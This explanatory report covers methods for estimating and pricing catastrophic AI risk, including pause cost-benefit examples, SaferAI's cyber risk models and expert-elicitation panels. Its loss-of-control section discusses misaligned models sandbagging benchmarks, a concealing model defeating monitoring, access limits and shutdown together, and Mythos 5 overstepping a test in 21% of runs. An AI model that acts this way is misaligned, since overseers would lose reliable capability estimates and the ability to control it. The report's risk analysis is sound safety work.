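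The weak point is the assumed 0.1-point reduction. The argument for it is that, across the many possible worlds consistent with what we know today, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is plausible, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. On the cautious figures, the package fails if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points.

Longtermists, who care particularly about the distant future, often count everyone who would never be born because of extinction. If 100 trillion people could still live and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss from extinction is $1 sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros), and the break-even probability for the pause drops to 2 in 10 trillion.

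Shulman and Thornley think this goes too far. A government that accepted such figures would have to cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to stay out of slightly risky fields, and build sealed colonies where people trained to restart civilisation. Voters would soon remove such a government. They also think these policies would add little safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each new measure has less risk left to remove. If a 1% risk requires two steps and two measures each halve the chance of one step, the first measure removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter of a point.

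Those who count future generations can reply that this argument concerns what voters will accept, and that a loss is no smaller because voters refuse to pay to prevent it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill are among the philosophers who hold that the expected number of future people is enormous. Longtermists usually add that those lives would probably be good, and that a future with more good lives is better. If these claims are true, a government that follows present voters will undercount future people, who can't vote yet. The reply also weakens the second half of the argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis gets most of the available safety only while cheap measures remain unfunded.

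Shulman and Thornley still count the future, through what living people would pay out of concern for it. A contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually for refuges where survivors could rebuild. The dispute changes little in the pause example, because a developer who accepts a loss figure of $80 quadrillion already has to pause at any risk a test could detect, unless the measure of loss has a ceiling, as some theorists propose.

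### Severity scales in surveys and laws

Many surveys and laws avoid a single loss figure by listing several kinds of harm at the same level of severity. One example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It calls an outcome catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable intangible harm such as global democratic collapse.

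At $10 million a life, a million deaths are a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. In the pause example, the break-even probability is 0.2% for a $100 billion loss and 0.002% for a million deaths. If an expert gives a 0.1% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome, the developer should keep the model running if the expert meant a $100 billion loss and pause it if the expert meant a million deaths.

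Other scales have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a major harm event as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments moved the act closer to California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people or $1 billion. Dividing each money threshold by the corresponding number of people gives the value of a life that would make the two equal.

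| Scale | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

If the two laws counted only deaths, their values would be close to those US agencies use. But both laws count serious injuries the same as deaths, while agencies value most injuries at much less. The surveys' values are far from the agencies', in opposite directions.

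Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their next level down, "severe", goes up to a million deaths but only $10 billion in financial loss. That implies $10,000 a death, so the dollar value implied for a death varies tenfold within one scale.

This is less of a problem for a legislature than for a forecaster. A threshold in a law decides who must publish a safety plan or report an incident, so it only needs to cover the serious cases. Someone calculating expected loss needs to know how far above the threshold the harm would go, and the definition in SB 53 doesn't distinguish sixty deaths from eight billion.

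### Harms without a price

Leaving the loss of democracy out of the sum values it at zero. One alternative is to ask people what they would pay to avoid a small chance of it, as agencies do for deaths. Shulman and Thornley cite precedents from the US Department of Justice, which has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. To justify a rule on prisons, the department also counted what Americans would pay to prevent rape.

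Suppose each of 330 million Americans would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of permanent authoritarian rule. Together they would pay $33 billion. Dividing that total by the probability gives a loss of $33 trillion. The break-even probability for the pause would then be about 6 in a million.

The $100 is hard to trust. When William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in the early 1990s what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds, the average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. If people offer nearly the same sum for a hundred times as many birds, they may also fail to distinguish a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing democracy from a 1-in-100,000 chance. If they would pay $100 to avoid either risk, the loss calculated from the second would be a hundred times as large.

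A developer can also work backwards and calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify a pause, which is easier than putting an exact figure on the loss. If the developer thinks the chance that the model helps to end American democracy is 0.0001, pausing is worthwhile when the loss exceeds $2 trillion, or about $6,000 for each American. Someone who can't put an exact price on democracy may still be sure that it is worth more than that. The method still needs a probability, which forecasters can at least try to estimate. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many of the ten largest economies a published index would class as authoritarian by 2040.

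The method fails when the required price falls within the range where people are unsure. It also doesn't settle how long the harm would last. The harm from a fraudulent election may last only four years, while a regime that used AI to prevent any future revolt might last for generations, and most of its victims would be people a survey today can't reach.

### Whose loss counts

A company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and its value briefly rose above $2 trillion in trading the next day (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

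If a $2 trillion company's model killed a million people, a loss of $10 trillion, the owners would lose only $2 trillion even if courts held the company liable for everything. The break-even probability is 2 in 100,000 when counting the full loss and 10 in 100,000 when counting only the owners' loss. If the true probability lies between the two, the owners gain by keeping the model running, but the public would be better off with a pause. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the owners' break-even probability is 40,000 times the one based on the full loss.

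Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Victims would recover less than the $2 trillion, because most of a company's market value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe would destroy before anyone could collect it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money Anthropic has on hand at about $131 billion, which would cover about 1.3% of a $10 trillion loss.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated public purpose. This duty gives directors a reason to consider the whole $10 trillion. But it doesn't specify how much profit to give up for each life, so two boards with the same duty could reach opposite decisions about a pause.

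A regulator can use the social figure directly. Governments could also charge developers for the part of the expected loss that falls on others, or require insurance, though no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, but such a tax wouldn't by itself make a developer more willing to pause, because the developer would owe the same amount whether or not it paused.

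### What a pause costs

The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the closest real case to the pause example, although a government order caused it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), all the company's other models stayed available.

We can't tell from the revenue figures what those 19 days cost. Dujmovic notes in *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter, that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $47 billion in mid-May to more than $65 billion at the end of July. The first figure predates both models, and customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before it was withdrawn, too briefly for many to depend on it. Withdrawing a model after a year would probably cost much more.

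The $200 million pause also becomes a smaller share of revenue as the company grows. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), or about $2.5 billion every four weeks. That is roughly half the third-quarter rate, so the pause would have cost 8% of four weeks' revenue in the first half and 4% in the third quarter.

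Investors' expectations offer another measure. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts from before and after the order. The median forecast of Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, which FutureSearch attributes to SpaceX's successful listing. The 10th-percentile forecast fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses, but they suggest that the order hurt owners mainly by raising the chance of something going badly wrong later.

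For a company this size, even a slight loss of confidence could cost far more than the lost sales. A lasting 1% fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion company is $15 billion, 75 times the assumed cost of the pause. Including that loss would raise the break-even probability for a $100 billion catastrophe from 0.002 to 0.15, and most developers would keep the model running. A regulator should count much less of the $15 billion, because if customers move to a rival, the rival's owners gain much of what the first company's owners lose.

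The regulator should count customers' own losses. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose Canadian developers were building its product with Fable 5, sued over the lost access and called the harm existential, according to Dujmovic. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million of them each lost $5 worth of use, the total would be $1 billion, five times the assumed cost of the pause. People who could do the same work with an older model would lose less.

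Other harms outlast the pause. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model returned with a new safety filter that flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Business Standard reported that the company's prospectus warns that similar government measures could significantly harm its reputation. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model, and that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries. A voluntary pause would create less fear of government orders, though customers might take it as an admission that the model was dangerous.

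A pause can also cause deaths if people were using the model to find software flaws before attackers did, or to help diagnose patients. At $10 million a death, 20 extra deaths would add $200 million to the cost of the pause, doubling it.

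## Building an estimate from scenarios

To use the break-even probability, a developer still has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is. When engineers have no past disasters to count, they usually divide a possible disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, did this for nuclear power stations. It used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences.

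Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at one step and a 40% chance at another. If the attack needs both steps, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If either step is enough and the attacker tries both independently, the chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6), or 70%.

### SaferAI's six-step method

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has adapted this approach to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, target and attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are realistic, have happened before, or are likely to become easier with AI.

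The second step is to split each scenario into factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. The third is to estimate each factor assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. Experts review these baseline estimates. As a test, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

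The fourth step is to choose something measurable that indicates how much an AI model could help attackers. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In the fifth step, experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. The last step combines all the estimates into a yearly loss.

### One cyber model, from inputs to yearly harm

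*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one of them, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. These are the baseline estimates for each step, without AI.

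| Step | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collect the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep remote control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

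The attack succeeds only if every step does, so multiplying the most likely probabilities for each step gives a 6.4% chance of success. The risk model has 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, and a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The yearly loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

Some of these inputs were themselves calculated by multiplying guesses. The estimate of 10 gangs starts from about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with rented ransomware. The researchers assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of that subset both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do so break in through software flaws. The resulting range is 1 to 40 gangs.

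They had three estimates of the number of attempts, 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. The estimate of 350 assumes that 10% of attempts succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4%, it would be about 550, which is above the top of their range.

The total can at least be compared with real data. It implies that each gang collects $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the trade earned at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis counted for 2024.

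### Carrying the uncertainty through

The $102 million estimate uses only the most likely value of each factor. To include the ranges, Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. After 100,000 runs, the results show how widely the yearly loss could vary given what the experts believe. Using one expert per run preserves the tendency of experts who are pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about the others.

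The factors are linked in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each factor to those it influences. The benchmark scores influence all the experts' estimates for AI-assisted attacks, and each step's chance of success is conditional on the previous step succeeding. If a new model solves harder tasks, an analyst can change the score and recalculate the loss.

For the ransomware scenario, the simulation gives these yearly losses.

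| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million estimate is almost the same as the baseline, but this doesn't mean that AI adds nothing, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline is a product of most likely values, while $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, and these methods can give very different results. With the 2025 models, multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives a chance of success of about 11%, but the simulated distribution peaks at 1.6%.

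Expected loss is based on the average, not on either of these. The average is higher than the most likely value when the range extends further above that value than below it. For quantities such as the number of gangs, SaferAI calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the lowest value is 1, the most likely 10 and the highest 49, the average is 15. Using rough averages for every factor would raise the $102 million baseline to about $170 million.

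A developer could compare these losses with the $200 million cost in the pause example. Even $2.9 billion a year is only about $224 million every four weeks, and much of that loss would occur without the developer's model, so this scenario alone would rarely justify a pause. But the calculation covers about 128 moderately expensive crimes a year, and the developer is mainly worried about a single enormous loss.

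### Limits of the cyber models

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, partly because the method probably underestimates rare, very large losses. It does so because experts give a range for the average damage, and extreme cases are hard to allow for intuitively. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 spread as widely as NotPetya, malware that did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. That would add $1 million to the average loss per attack, more than doubling it. At 128 successful attacks a year, such an attack would happen about once in 78 years, so a few years of ransomware data would probably not include one.

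The benchmarks are also weak evidence about real attacks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws. Neither tests ransom negotiation, but the researchers tie their estimate of successful extortion to Cybench. No data connects a benchmark score to a gang's success rate, so the experts have to guess the connection. The researchers also assume that attackers can use the AI without restriction and that defenders don't improve in response.

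Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack described above. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts. Where both groups made estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of how much AI multiplies the total loss was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the humans are closer to the truth, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be far too low.

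Oddly, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the top of a range lowers its average even if the actual risk hasn't changed, so at least some of the apparent improvement came from how the estimates were made.

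### Pricing catastrophes that nobody has seen

SaferAI chose its scenarios largely from attacks that criminals already carry out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes including catastrophes with no precedent, using terrorism insurance as a model. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

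Their mathematics starts from the compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model. The total loss up to time *t* is

*X(t)* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*<sub>*N(t)*</sub>

where *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes so far and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate *λ*, however long it has been since the last one. If the average loss from each is *ξ*, the expected total is *λ* × *t* × *ξ*. With a rate of 0.026 a year and an average loss of $100 billion, the expected loss is $2.6 billion a year, or $200 million every four weeks, exactly the cost of the pause.

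Nobody can estimate *λ* and *ξ* for an event that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one team regularly write detailed scenarios, which would move events from the unimagined class to the imagined one. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would then estimate each event's rate and average loss. An agency would add these to the estimates for observed catastrophes, publish the total and commission the next scenario.

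In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway to it. If a tenth of them died and each death were valued at $10 million, the loss would be $5 billion. If such an attack happened once every 1,000 years on average, it would add $5 million a year to the expected loss.

The main result is that an analyst who skips this exercise underestimates losses on average. If the analyst has a chance *π* of noticing a particular imagined risk anyway, the estimate falls short by an average of (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*. For a catastrophe with a rate of 0.001 a year, a loss of $100 billion and a 30% chance of being noticed, the shortfall is $70 million a year. The analyst also underestimates how variable the losses are. Carpenter and colleagues find that the exercise helps most in its early rounds, before other analysts start to think of the same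 risks.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the formula measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimates rather than the true risk. Leaving out any scenario with a positive estimated loss lowers the total, even if the estimate is wrong. If the underwriters' figures are ten times too high, the analyst who ignored the scenario may be closer to the truth. The paper allows for errors in the estimated losses, but in the basic model these average out to zero. It then discusses what happens when frightened writers and underwriters overestimate a catastrophe.

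The insurance precedent also supports only half of the proposal, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely the bomb is. Underwriters have property records to help them estimate the loss, but very little to help them estimate the likelihood. Adding detail to a scenario makes the loss easier to estimate but the scenario less probable, since a bomb on one particular corner at 11 a.m. on one particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. The underwriters would have to estimate a rate for all similar attacks, and the agency would have to make sure that no two scenarios covered the same attacks.

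The estimate also assumes that the average loss is finite, which is false for some heavy-tailed distributions, and that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has imagined it. The constant arrival rate is convenient but doubtful for AI, because a first catastrophe might lead governments to shut down similar models, or might reveal a fault that thousands of copies share. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a constant rate may suit a scheming model, which would avoid acting predictably. That is possible, but such a model might also wait for an unusually good opportunity.

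### From misuse to loss of control

In the pause example, the danger comes from the model itself. Murray and colleagues believe their method extends to loss of control, which still involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm, but they say this needs testing. Some of the method's inputs are easy to translate. The number of attackers could become the number of running copies, and the number of attempts could become the number of occasions when a copy could do serious damage.

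Analysts can't estimate the risk of losing control of an AI by starting from a baseline without AI, as they can for ransomware. That baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any estimated increase gives zero. They would have to estimate the risk directly, without years of records like those for ransomware.

Benchmarks are also less trustworthy for misalignment than for criminal misuse, because a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on a test. Murray and colleagues point out that this would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, and that the probability of deliberate underperformance would then matter more than any other input.

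Some of the numbers can come from incidents. For example, Mythos 5 went beyond the UK AI Security Institute's test in 21% of runs. An analyst could use that rate as a starting point for estimating how often a model oversteps its instructions under similar conditions, but it gives little idea of how often overstepping would lead to a catastrophe.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such difficulties. It covers cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but only some kinds of loss of control. It compares SaferAI's method with a proposal to use larger Bayesian networks, which would estimate the chance of crossing a danger threshold and include defences as factors.

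The arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, which makes it hard to represent a model that adapts to its monitors while the monitors adapt to it. These networks also need many estimates, since a factor with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination. There is no agreement yet on which kind of diagram suits which risk, so teams that choose different kinds may find their results hard to compare.

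Jackson and colleagues also warn that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. This could be the most serious problem for loss of control, because one hidden ability could undermine several estimates at once, as it could with Anthropic's ratings.

Safety engineers often draw such cases as a bow-tie, with causes on the left, the loss of control in the middle, consequences on the right, and safeguards on both sides. Suppose the model in the pause example is sure to attempt something harmful within four weeks, and a $100 billion catastrophe follows only if access limits, monitoring and emergency shutdown all fail, each of which has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and the expected loss is $100 million,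 so the developer keeps the model running.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is good at concealment. If it is, each safeguard fails 55% of the time, and if it isn't, each fails 5% of the time. Each safeguard still has a 10% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is (0.1 × 0.55³) + (0.9 × 0.05³), or about 0.017. The expected loss is $1.7 billion, and the developer should pause.

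SaferAI's method can account for safeguards that tend to fail together in principle, because experts estimate the probability of each step given that the previous steps succeeded. In this example, the correct failure probabilities are 10% for the first safeguard, 33% for the second if the first fails, and 52% for the third if both fail. An expert who considers each safeguard separately will estimate 10% for all three.

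### Does multiplying guesses bias the answer?

Critics of long chains of probabilities argue that almost any event looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall. Trump won, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the estimate as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who had survived three stages plainly had a better than 50% chance of surviving the fourth, although one surprise does not prove that 2% was wrong.

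Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives the correct result, however many steps there are, if each figure is a correct probability given the steps before it. But people are often reluctant to call a step nearly certain, and small underestimates compound. Ten steps at 95% each give a 60% chance of the whole scenario happening, while ten at 80% give 11%.

Multiplying typical guesses also produces a total that is too low. Suppose an analyst multiplies guesses for five independent factors, and each true value is equally likely to be three times the guess or a third of it. The average of each factor is 1.67 times the guess, so the average of the product is about 13 times the analyst's total. Monte Carlo simulation corrects this error if the experts' ranges are wide enough.

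The bias can go the other way when the true probabilities are very small. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in 1,000, all three fail together one time in a billion. An expert who will not go below 1% for any safeguard will get one in a million, which is 1,000 times too high. For an $80 quadrillion loss, whose break-even probability is 2.5 in a billion, that mistake would make the developer pause the model even though keeping it running has the lower expected loss.

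No standard correction works for every chain, so it helps to estimate the same risk with different numbers of steps. Murray and colleagues note that a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, lets experts use what they know about past results. Narrower questions are easier to connect to a benchmark, but they leave out routes that nobody listed, and two experts may picture different attacks when they answer. If the broad and narrow estimates differ by a factor of 50, the analyst should find out why before using either.

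A model can also include a "leak" term for routes it doesn't list. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. In the pause example, suppose the listed routes give a $100 billion catastrophe a total chance of 0.0001 in four weeks, so the expected loss is only $10 million. If the missing routes add a chance of 0.0025, the expected loss rises to $260 million and the developer should pause.

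## Eliciting and combining expert judgments

When there are too few records to estimate the probabilities in a scenario model, they have to come from experts. An ordinary meeting is a poor way to get them, because juniors defer to seniors and estimates drift towards the first number mentioned. Structured expert elicitation instead uses a fixed procedure to collect and combine the experts' probabilities. The best-known procedures are Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model.

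### Three procedures and their records

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously and give their reasons. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organiser reports the mean or median. In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but the estimates were never tested against a real outcome.

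Delphi does fairly well on questions whose answers researchers can check. In a 1999 review of the experiments by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individuals' answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so specialists facing harder questions may not do as well.

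In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first researches the question and answers it alone. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them, but they do not have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates, usually with equal weights.

For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. The analyst can then stretch everyone's range to the same confidence level. If an expert guesses 10 and is 60% confident that the truth lies between 4 and 20, a simple stretch to 90% multiplies the distance from the guess to each end by 1.5, which gives a range of 1 to 25.

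Murray and colleagues used IDEA for their ransomware estimates, and experienced forecasters questioned the experts' reasoning during the discussion. One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

In a test of IDEA, Victoria Hemming and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef, then compared the forecasts with the results. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals. Discussion improved the estimates further, partly because it revealed that people had understood some questions differently.

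Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how much they know. The analyst mixes the real questions with "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each one, the experts give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 95% chance of falling below. The weight is then

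weight = calibration × information

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two experts each give ranges for ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the range, one falls above it, and eight fall inside, four on each side of the median. That gives a calibration score of about 0.83. For the second expert, three true answers fall below the range, two fall above it, and five fall inside, which gives a score of about 0.014. Even if the second expert's narrower ranges gave twice the first expert's information score, the first expert would get about 30 times the weight.

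Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 such studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Performance weights scored higher because they gave narrower ranges, although equal weights were still better calibrated.

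### Two panels with very different numbers

The MIT survey by Saeri and colleagues was a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and the comments explaining them.

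On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carry on as they are. Even with cost-effective precautions, the average was at least 5% for all 24. The table gives five of the highest figures.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
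| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of panel, whose 339 experts answer forecasting questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked it about AI catastrophe in the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years because of AI. The experts' median estimates follow.

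| AI catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.3% for 2030 when no scenario is specified, about a seventieth of the MIT panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

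### Where the gap comes from

The biggest reason the estimates differ is probably the threshold for catastrophe. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, while the MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable intangible harm as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, about 50 times the panel's 0.3% for the larger catastrophe.

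The threshold can't explain everything, though. Both surveys use the same money limit, but the MIT panel's death threshold is a million rather than 50, so its event should be less likely, unless its experts were thinking mostly of intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. Yet they gave a probability of 21.5% for a single risk.

Some of the remaining difference comes from averaging. If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 13%. The MIT study reports means, and Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Means are more practical when a question has several possible answers, because the means of people's probabilities add up to 100% and the medians often don't. For this reason, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) uses means for questions with several outcomes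 and medians for single events.

The answer format probably matters too. Someone with no idea how bad a risk is might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe. The panel's highest average was 21.5%. Psychologists have found that people lean towards an even spread, so this scale may draw higher answers than a direct question about catastrophe. Experts could still put nothing on catastrophe, as one did for discrimination by AI, giving 70% to "substantial" harm and 30% to "severe". But because the panel was asked about 24 risks separately, the tendency towards an even spread could raise the estimate for each one.

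Different groups also give different answers to similar questions. A forecast listed on the public forecasting site Metaculus, on the page *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), put the chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 at 40%, well above the 15% for a milder event. To separate the effects of format, averaging and choice of experts, someone would have to ask the same people in several ways.

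### Could all 24 answers be right?

Probabilities are coherent if they can all be true under the laws of probability. If the 24 risks excluded each other, their chances could add up to no more than 100%. They add up to at least 210%, counting 18 risks at 10% and six at 5%. The answers are therefore coherent only if more than one catastrophe could happen or one catastrophe could count under several risks.

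Both are possible, so the answers pass the test. They are consistent with any chance of at least one catastrophe from 21.5%, the largest single figure, to 100%. If the risks were independent, that chance would be at least 89%. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The total of 210% narrows the range a little, because it means the expected number of risks with a catastrophic outcome is at least 2.1. If the chance of any catastrophe were only 21.5%, futures with a catastrophe would need to have catastrophic outcomes under about ten of the 24 headings on average. That is hard to believe for headings as different as environmental harm, false information and weapons. An AI-designed pandemic might reasonably count under four, say dangerous capabilities, weapons, competition and governance failure. If the average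 were four, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 52%.

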